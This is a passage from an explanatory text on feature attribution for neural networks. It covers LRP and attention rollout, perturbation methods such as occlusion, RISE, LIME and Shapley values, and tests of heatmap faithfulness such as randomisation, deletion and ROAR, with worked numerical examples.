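The positive-only version of LRP has a related problem, although it doesn't discard signals at the ReLUs. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, under this rule, relevance depends less and less on its starting point as it passes down through many layers.

Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes on 40% and 60%. If the relevance for "cat" starts entirely in the first unit and the relevance for "dog" entirely in the second, they become more alike at each step:

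| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer mixes the relevance using only non-negative shares, so later steps cannot restore differences between classes once they are lost. After enough layers, every class gets the same heatmap apart from its overall strength. Convolutional layers mix relevance more slowly than fully connected ones because each unit passes it only to a small area.

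Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs. They compared each method's heatmap for the correct class with its heatmap for a random class, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The affected methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Allowing some negative relevance didn't always help. LRP's alpha-beta rule multiplies positive shares by α and negative shares by β, but its heatmaps still converged with the common choice α = 2 and β = 1.

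The basic rule doesn't have this problem, because it matches gradient times input. DeepLIFT avoids it too, because positive and negative contributions can influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well. They also tested using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, changing the class could then brighten or darken whole regions but couldn't bring out different details within them. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination did not solve the problem.

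Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the flaw partly because standard photographs usually show one kind of object, so a map of the object looks right for the predicted class. A picture with both a cat and a dog is a better test.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, seem to come with an explanation already built in. They divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keep a list of numbers for each position. An attention layer updates the list at position t using a weighted average over positions, including t itself:

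outputₜ = Σₖ Aₜₖ vₖ

where vₖ is the value vector computed from position k, and the attention weights Aₜₖ are positive and sum to 1. It is tempting to read a large weight as a sign that a token was important.

A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more. The weights also don't show whether a contribution raises or lowers the score of a particular answer. And after the first layer, the numbers at a position contain information from other tokens, so attention to a position isn't the same as attention to the word originally there.

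Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, deals with the last of these problems by tracing attention through all the layers. A layer usually has several sets of attention weights, called heads, which rollout first averages into one matrix A. Transformers add each layer's input to its output, so rollout treats half of the information at a position as coming from the position itself. It therefore replaces A with ½A + ½I, where I is the identity matrix, and multiplies the resulting matrices for all layers.

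Suppose in each of two layers the first token attends to the two tokens with weights (0.6, 0.4), and the second with weights (0.2, 0.8). Adding the identity and halving gives rows of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying this matrix by itself gives (0.66, 0.34) and (0.17, 0.83), so rollout attributes 66% of the information at the first position to the first token.

Rollout still ignores the value vectors and the fully connected layers between the attention layers, and it gives the same result for every possible answer. It also multiplies non-negative matrices, so it tends to lose information with depth, as positive-only LRP does. If 12 layers used the same weights, the two rows would differ by only about 0.01.

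### Relevance propagation in transformers

LRP can account for the value vectors and the chosen answer, but two parts of a transformer break conservation. The first is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size. A simplified version divides two features by their joint length. For (3, 4), the length is 5 and the first output is 3/5 = 0.6. Gradient times input gives the features scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero instead of 0.6. The scores sum to zero for any input, because multiplying both features by the same positive factor doesn't change the output.

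One solution is to treat the length as a constant during the backward pass. The first output is then x1/5, and its relevance of 0.6 goes entirely to the first feature. The second problem is that the attention weights depend on the input. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes two earlier methods, conservative propagation and DAVE, that hold both the attention weights and the normalisation statistics fixed and send relevance only through the value vectors.

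This restores conservation, but it assigns no relevance to a word for directing attention to another. If the word "capital" causes a model to attend to "France" before it answers "Paris", the attention layer passes the relevance to "France" alone. AttnLRP, a 2024 method, also propagates relevance through the calculation of the attention weights, so "capital" can receive a share.

The fully connected layers also need a rule. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers left these layers out and applied rules only inside the attention blocks. The usual rule for the nonlinear functions in the fully connected layers now passes relevance through unchanged.

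These methods require little computation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a close relative of AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass. Integrated Gradients needs one backward pass for each point on its path. For a language model, one pass explains one output token, so explaining a long answer token by token still takes many passes.

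*Playing the Network Backward* also introduces its own version of LRP, which treats the backward pass as a game between two players who choose routes through the network. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, a variant that held the attention weights fixed achieved a localisation score of 0.711, better than all the methods it was compared with, including those designed for transformers. Using the ordinary gradient through the attention blocks instead reduced the score to 0.624. However, the researchers chose the settings for good localisation, which doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

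Faithfulness matters more now that researchers use attributions to change models as well as to explain them to people. *Playing the Network Backward* lists recent work that uses attributions to correct spurious behaviour in vision models, to find the attention heads that language models use to retrieve information, and to steer generated text towards the evidence. If an attribution identifies the wrong head, researchers will modify or study the wrong part of the model.

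## Attribution by removing parts of the input

The attribution methods described so far need a network's gradients or the values of its internal units. A more direct way to find out whether part of an input matters is to remove it, run the network again and see how the output changes. This only requires submitting inputs and reading scores, so it works on any classifier, including one available only through a web service. It can also explain any number that a model returns, including the entropy of its prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods of this kind. Each requires choosing how to remove a feature, which output to measure, and how to turn the results into scores.

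### Occlusion

The simplest method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and N is the set of all features, the score of feature i is

aᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i).

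Covering the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball". A strong response inside a network doesn't guarantee a large effect on its output. In a photograph of a car, for example, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but covering the wheel affected the classification most.

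Occlusion takes d + 1 runs of the network for an input with d features. For photographs, the number of runs depends on the size of the square and the distance between its positions. A square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 × 21 = 441 positions on a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and thought 35 pixels was a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

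If zero stands for an absent input, the capped-sum network outputs 0 with neither input and 1 with either or both. At (1, 1), removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. These scores correctly describe the effect of removing one input at a time, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither input matters. Similarly, covering one dog in a photograph of two may hardly lower the score for "dog".

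### RISE

Removing many parts at once can reveal such backups. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random parts of a photograph thousands of times and score each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. With K masks, the estimate is

aᵢ ≈ (1 / pK) Σₖ f(x ⊙ mₖ) · mₖ(i)

where mₖ(i) is the value of mask k at pixel i (1 for visible, 0 for black), ⊙ multiplies the photograph by the mask pixel by pixel, and p is the average mask value.

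Masking each pixel independently would allow an enormous number of masks, and the resulting speckle could disturb the network. RISE therefore starts from a grid of 7 × 7 cells, keeps each cell with probability one half, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph, and shifts it randomly. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, but some maps were still noisy. In a photograph of sheep where ResNet-50 had detected a cow, one map showed that the evidence for "cow" came from the only black sheep.

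At (1, 1), the capped-sum network returns 1 whenever x1 or x2 is present, so RISE gives each a score of 1. A third input that the network ignores would score (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, because x1 and x2 are still kept or removed at random when it is present. Only the differences within a RISE map are therefore informative. Subtracting the average output when a feature is absent would give the three inputs scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Covert and colleagues point out that this difference is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists use to measure power in voting.

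### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple formula to the outputs for altered copies of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and grey out random selections of them. The formula is

g(z) = b₀ + Σᵢ bᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The coefficients bᵢ are the scores. LIME chooses them to minimise

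Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where f(z) is the network's output for the altered copy and D is its distance from the original. The width σ sets how quickly the weight of a copy fades with distance. To keep the explanation readable, LIME also limits the number of superpixels in the formula, for example to ten.

The choice of σ affects the scores. For the capped-sum network at (1, 1), the four possible copies have outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, the fit gives each input a score of 0.5 and sets b₀ to 0.25. The formula then predicts 1.25 at (1, 1), where the true output is 1, so completeness fails. With σ = 1 and ordinary distance, each input's score falls to 0.27. As σ shrinks further, the scores approach 0, the same result as occlusion.

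One text classifier, which was not a neural network, sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The superpixels limit what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no set of visible and grey patches can explain the prediction. A linear formula may also fit poorly if the network is strongly nonlinear near the photograph, although LIME can report how good the fit is. In 2016, explaining one prediction of the Inception image classifier took about ten minutes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the formula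 to random samples introduces uncertainty. A user can check for this by running LIME again with different random copies.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which average over all orders of adding the features, need no σ. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what i adds at that point.

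In the capped-sum network, whichever input comes first gets all the credit, so each input's average score is 0.5. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that this averaging rule is the only one that always satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total change, interchangeable features score the same, a feature that never changes the output scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores.

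| Method | Score of each input at (1, 1) | What the score measures | Runs for d features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | The drop when only this input is removed | d + 1 |
| RISE | 1 | The average output when this input is present | Thousands of random masks |
| LIME | Between 0 and 0.5, depending on σ | The input's coefficient in a local linear formula | Often thousands of random copies |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | The input's share of the rise from 0 to 1 | 2ᵈ |

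Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) observe in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that researchers have not agreed on what a correct attribution is. In this example, the right method depends on what the user wants to know. Occlusion shows whether the answer would change if one input were removed, and Shapley values show how to divide the credit among the inputs.

Shapley values can also be identical for two functions that occlusion distinguishes. The product x1·x2 is 1 at (1, 1), and removing either input reduces it to 0. Each input's Shapley value is 0.5, as in the capped-sum network, even though the product requires both inputs and either one is enough for the capped sum. Occlusion gives each input a value of 1 for the product and 0 for the capped sum. Computing exact Shapley values already produces the outputs needed for occlusion, so both can be reported without running the network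 again.

### KernelSHAP and sampling error

Exact Shapley values need every combination of features. Twenty features take about a million runs, and the 49 cells of a RISE grid would take about 560 trillion. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a way to estimate them by regression. They proved that a linear fit like LIME's gives exactly the Shapley values if it has no limit on complexity and weights each set of present features by

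π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the formula to match the network's output exactly in those two cases.

For the capped-sum network, the two exact matches require b₀ = 0 and b₁ + b₂ = 1. Each of the other two sets contains one input, gives an output of 1 and has a weight of 0.5. The regression therefore minimises 0.5(b₁ − 1)² + 0.5(b₂ − 1)² under these constraints, which gives b₁ = b₂ = 0.5. With ten features, a set containing one feature has a weight of 0.1 and a set containing five has a weight of 0.0014. Nearly empty and nearly full sets get more weight because they better isolate the effect of single features.

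The resulting method, KernelSHAP, fits the formula to a random sample of sets, so its scores vary from run to run. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that nearly all of the error was random variation rather than systematic bias. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They also found that pairing each sampled set with its complement, the set of all the other features, reached the same accuracy with about a ninth of the samples on average.

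Covert and Lee recommend sampling until the largest standard deviation among the scores is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If this ratio is 4% after 1,000 samples, reaching 1% will take about 16,000. They tested these techniques on tree-based models and logistic regression, so the savings may differ for deep networks. The error estimate covers only the sampling, so it would be just as small if the method had removed the features in an unsuitable way.

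### What "absent" means

Most networks can't accept an input with a gap in it, so every removal method has to put something in the gap. The usual choices are:

- **A fixed value, such as zero or grey.** This needs only one run per set of features, but it has the same weakness as a baseline in Integrated Gradients. Turning a black patch black removes nothing.
- **A blurred copy.** Blurring removes detail, but Covert and colleagues note that large, smooth objects such as mountains remain visible.
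- **A draw from the data.** The program fills the gap with values from random training examples and averages the outputs. This is the marginal choice.
- **A draw given the remaining features.** The program uses only values that plausibly occur together with the features still present. This is the conditional choice.

If X is a random example from the data, x_S the values of the features in S, and X_rest the values that fill the gap, the last two are

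marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

where E is the average. Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional average, but KernelSHAP normally uses the marginal one because it is much easier to compute. The two are equal if the features are independent. Replacing missing features with their mean, another common shortcut, also assumes that the model is linear.

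### Two correlated features

Suppose a model receives two facts about a patient, whether he smokes (x1) and whether he carries a lighter (x2). Half of all patients smoke, half carry a lighter, and the two facts agree for 90% of patients. The model ignores the lighter and returns f = x1. For a smoker with a lighter, the two choices give:

| Facts present | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
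| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smoking only | 1 | 1 |
| Lighter only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of smoking** | **0.5** | **0.3** |
| **Shapley value of the lighter** | **0** | **0.2** |

The case for the marginal choice is that the model never uses the lighter, so the lighter should score zero. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional choice confuses association with causation, and recommend the marginal one for almost all purposes. A score of 0.2 for an input the model doesn't use would mislead a programmer looking for a fault in the model.

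The argument for the conditional choice is that if f(x) is the probability of a disease given all the facts, then v(S) should be its probability given only the facts in S. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of the data, only the conditional average turns the model's outputs into probabilities that are consistent with one another. On this view the lighter should get credit, because someone who knew only about it could predict the model's output fairly well.

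The marginal choice also runs the model on combinations that may never occur. Suppose smoking and carrying a lighter always go together, and compare f = x1 with a second model:

g = x1 + 10(x1 − x2)

The two models agree on every real patient, and conditional Shapley values give smoking and the lighter 0.25 each under either model. But the marginal choice also creates smokers without lighters, for whom g returns 11. Under g, the marginal scores are 5.5 for smoking and −5 for the lighter. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to the marginal choice in risk management because it can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

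A defender of the marginal choice can reply that these scores describe g correctly. Its output would change sharply for a smoker without a lighter, and the conditional scores don't show this. The marginal choice is therefore better for finding out how a model uses its inputs, and the conditional choice for finding out what the inputs reveal about its predictions. If an explanation is labelled only "Shapley values", the reader can't tell which choice was used.

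### Masked images and generative infilling

The problem of unreal combinations is worse for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and a grey square is unlike anything in most training sets. If the score falls when a grey square covers a patch, the network may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to the square. Petsiuk and colleagues describe how masking could even create false evidence, since a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph for a balloon if only that piece remains on a plain background. The same difficulty affects tests that evaluate a heatmap by deleting pixels.

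Blurring avoids the sharp edges that cause such mistakes, but it leaves some of the evidence in place. Another solution is to train a second network to predict the first one's output from masked images. The second network learns to treat the masked areas as missing. Covert and colleagues prove that, with a suitable training loss, the ideal second network computes the conditional average. In practice, the quality of the explanation depends on how well the second network imitates the first.

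Generative infilling keeps the original network and uses a generative model to fill the masked part of the image with something plausible, such as more grass where a dog was standing on a lawn. Chang and colleagues did this in 2018 with FIDO-CA. If the generative model is perfect, each fill is a draw from the conditional distribution, and averaging the network's outputs over many fills gives the conditional v(S). Covert and colleagues report that Agarwal and Nguyen added infilling to occlusion, LIME and a blurring method in 2019, and saw improvements on numerous measures.

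However, infilling can put back the evidence that the user wanted to remove. In the first smoking example, smoking is the only fact the model uses, but occlusion with a conditional fill gives it a score of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the lighter makes smoking very likely. Similarly, if a dog's face is removed but its body is left visible, a generative model will probably fill the gap with a dog's face, and the score for "dog" will hardly change. The fills also reflect what the generative model learned from its training data. Users should therefore check some of the filled images before trusting the scores.

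## Testing whether heatmaps reflect the network

Attribution methods often produce different heatmaps for the same prediction, and researchers have no correct heatmap to compare them with because they don't already know which pixels the network used. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the network or the input and checking whether the heatmap responds as it should.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

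If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the trained weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test randomises the output layer, then the layer below it, and so on down to the input, producing a new heatmap at each stage. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). Randomising one layer at a time and leaving the rest intact gave similar results.

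The second test uses a new network trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. Large networks can memorise such labels, and the ones tested reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same heatmaps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't explain how the images relate to those correct labels.

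Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps mainly by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. They calculated it both on the signed scores and on their absolute values. For the ImageNet photographs, they also used two measures of visual similarity, the structural similarity index (SSIM) and a comparison of the edge directions in the two maps.

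Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as one would expect of a method that partly reconstructs the input. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised, and it still gave positive scores to most of the digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

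Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Multiplying by the input explains both findings. Suppose three pixels have the values 10, 1 and 0, and two random networks have the gradients (0.5, −0.8, 0.9) and (−0.4, 0.6, −0.7). Gradient times input gives (5, −0.8, 0) and (−4, 0.6, 0). In absolute values, the two maps rank the pixels identically, so the rank correlation is 1. With signs, the rankings are reversed and the correlation is −1. Over many random networks, the signed correlation would average zero, but the bright pixel would usually still have the largest absolute value. A heatmap that shows only absolute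 values therefore hides the signs, which depend most on the network.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks abrupt changes of brightness in an image without using training data or a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some heatmaps, especially those of guided backpropagation. Since the edges in a photograph often outline the object, a viewer can easily mistake them for the evidence behind the classification.

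Even the plain gradient of a random network, which has learned nothing, can produce a heatmap that marks edges. Suppose a filter with random weights (−0.2, 0.7) slides along a row of dark pixels (0) followed by light pixels (1), and the network adds up the ReLU outputs. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 0 at the dark pixels and 0.5 at the light ones, except at the last dark pixel, where it is −0.2. The gradient is constant within each uniform area because the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, and it changes at the edge because the pattern of active ReLUs changes there.

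### What a pass or a failure means

Critics accept that an explanation should depend on the network but dispute what the randomisation tests can establish. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A random network responds to it because nothing else is there, and a trained network because it determines the label. The two heatmaps can therefore be similar even if the attribution method works perfectly.

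To separate the two cases, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which they knew where the evidence was. In one, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the first kind. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both pictures for a random one. In another task, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the maps again differed clearly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. This shows that guided backpropagation's maps can reflect training, but not that they reliably distinguish between classes. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the test may be too easy to tell good methods apart.

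Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the similarity scores to rank methods. For two patches A and B at the same place in two heatmaps,

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If a program fills both heatmaps with independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. Pure noise thus gets a nearly ideal score, and a speckled gradient map benefits from the same effect.

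They also point out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should give it a score near zero both before and after randomisation. In a test with VGG-16, the surface of a lake and an area of grass remained irrelevant after the upper layers were randomised. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and both feed into a unit through random weights. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weaker group contributes more is about 3%.

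In residual networks, skip connections carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones. The heatmap barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed.

The results also depend on the type of network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to three networks that draw boxes around objects. They judged the maps for 15 images by eye and scored each combination of network and method on how much its maps changed. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation on that network is the same as the gradient.

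The randomisation test is still useful as a yes-or-no check of one method on one network and task, which is how Binder and colleagues recommend using it. A heatmap that stays the same when the network's behaviour changes can't help to find faults in what the network has learned, but passing the test doesn't guarantee that a heatmap is right.

### Deletion and insertion

Another kind of test changes the image instead of the network. A deletion test removes pixels from highest score to lowest and records the probability of the class after each step. If the scores are right, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. Each result is summarised by the area under the curve of probability against the number of pixels removed or added.

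Suppose a program removes four patches one at a time. If it follows one heatmap's ranking, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If it follows another's, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The areas under the two curves are 0.25 and 0.65, so the first heatmap does better.

Deletion results can contradict the randomisation tests. Binder and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs using a version of deletion that replaces the 30 highest-scoring regions with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. On average, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP substantially outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

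Deletion tests also have the same flaw as occlusion, because the erased patches can themselves confuse the network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information the networks needed, so most of the original drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

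### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR). The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels in each image, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

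The new network is trained on altered images, so they no longer reduce its accuracy just by being unfamiliar. A good method should remove the pixels that carry the most information, and so reduce accuracy more than random removal does.

Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on an artificial data set in which only four of the 16 features carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless features.

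They then compared 18 versions of attribution methods on ImageNet, photographs of food and photographs of birds, training five networks for each condition. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal on all three data sets, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the slopes before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's slope is 5 in one noisy copy and −5 in another, SmoothGrad gives it a score of 0 and SmoothGrad-Squared a score of 25.

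The basic methods did poorly partly because of how the program ranks the pixels. Squaring the pixels' scores, which discards their signs, made all three methods slightly better than random. Squaring can't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues left unexplained.

Retraining also changes what the benchmark measures, because the new network may use different evidence from the original one. Suppose the label in the earlier example of smokers and lighters depends only on smoking. The original network ignores the lighter, so a faithful attribution assigns all the relevance to smoking. But a new network trained without the smoking feature can still reach 90% accuracy by using the lighter. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, so they test several levels of removal.

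*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if the removed pixels form the shape of a cat, that shape still indicates a cat, so a method that finds the cat exactly may get a poor score.

Smooth maps also seem to have an advantage. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method, which produces more detailed maps. Smoothing those maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD. This bias is a serious fault in a test of faithfulness because blurring can make a map less accurate, as the comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM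 showed.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that two almost identical images with the same prediction can have very different explanations. The capped-sum network illustrates how this happens. Moving the input from (0.5, 0.49) to (0.5, 0.51) raises the output only from 0.99 to 1, but the gradient drops from its maximum of (1, 1) to (0, 0). The Integrated Gradients scores change much less, from (0.5, 0.49) to about (0.495, 0.505).

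Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the instability comes from the network itself, and they don't conclude that explanations are meaningless. In the example above, the gradient is correct at both points, because the network stops responding to its inputs once their sum passes 1. But either map alone would mislead a user about how the network behaves nearby. People can also falsify heatmaps, so a map from someone with an interest in the outcome is weak evidence about the network.

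Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual measures of stability penalise attribution methods for the weaknesses of networks. These measures compare an image with others that are close to it in pixel values. In one of their tests, adding noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. If the network responds differently to a copy, a faithful heatmap should differ too.

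They propose comparing only images that the network itself treats as similar. A copy x̃ of an image x counts as similar if

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the logit of the predicted class, and δ and ρ are limits chosen by the researcher. A generative model produces such copies for each image, and the instability score is the average distance between their heatmaps and the original's. To test the measure, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a poor network on each of three data sets. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, but an older measure changed the order. On CIFAR-10, for example, the older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good network and fourth for the poor one.

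Controlling for the output is an improvement, but the version they tested is loose. In their examples, the logit can differ by up to 5, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of almost 150. Similar logits can also arise for different reasons. In the capped-sum network, (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6) both give 0.9, but the first input contributes more in one case and the second in the other.

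A stable method can still be unfaithful to the network, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable. In these tests, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but did worst on a measure of faithfulness similar to deletion, while Integrated Gradients was among the less stable methods but did better on faithfulness.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When comparing results, they mostly looked at the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought that scores from different methods weren't directly comparable.

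Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. Suppose one explanation of a refused loan lists income, debt and age, and another lists debt, income and postcode. Their feature agreement is 2/3, but their rank agreement is 0.

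"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on news articles, photographs and two sets of personal records. The first set of records describes criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the second set, which describes loan applicants by 20 features, and on the news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1.

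For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored superpixels or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both score superpixels, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

Some of this disagreement is expected. On the records, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, which can rank features differently, as in the example of the two investments. Sarpong and Commey therefore trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see, such as the baseline.

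When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. It would be better to decide first whether the question concerns slopes or contributions, and relative to what baseline. Disagreement between methods suggests that at least one is wrong only if they answer the same question.

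*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network so that the methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This may make the network easier to explain, but agreement doesn't prove that the methods are faithful to it. Two methods can fail in the same way, as gradient times input and LRP's epsilon rule do in the capped-sum network at (1, 1).

### Dead salmon and random networks

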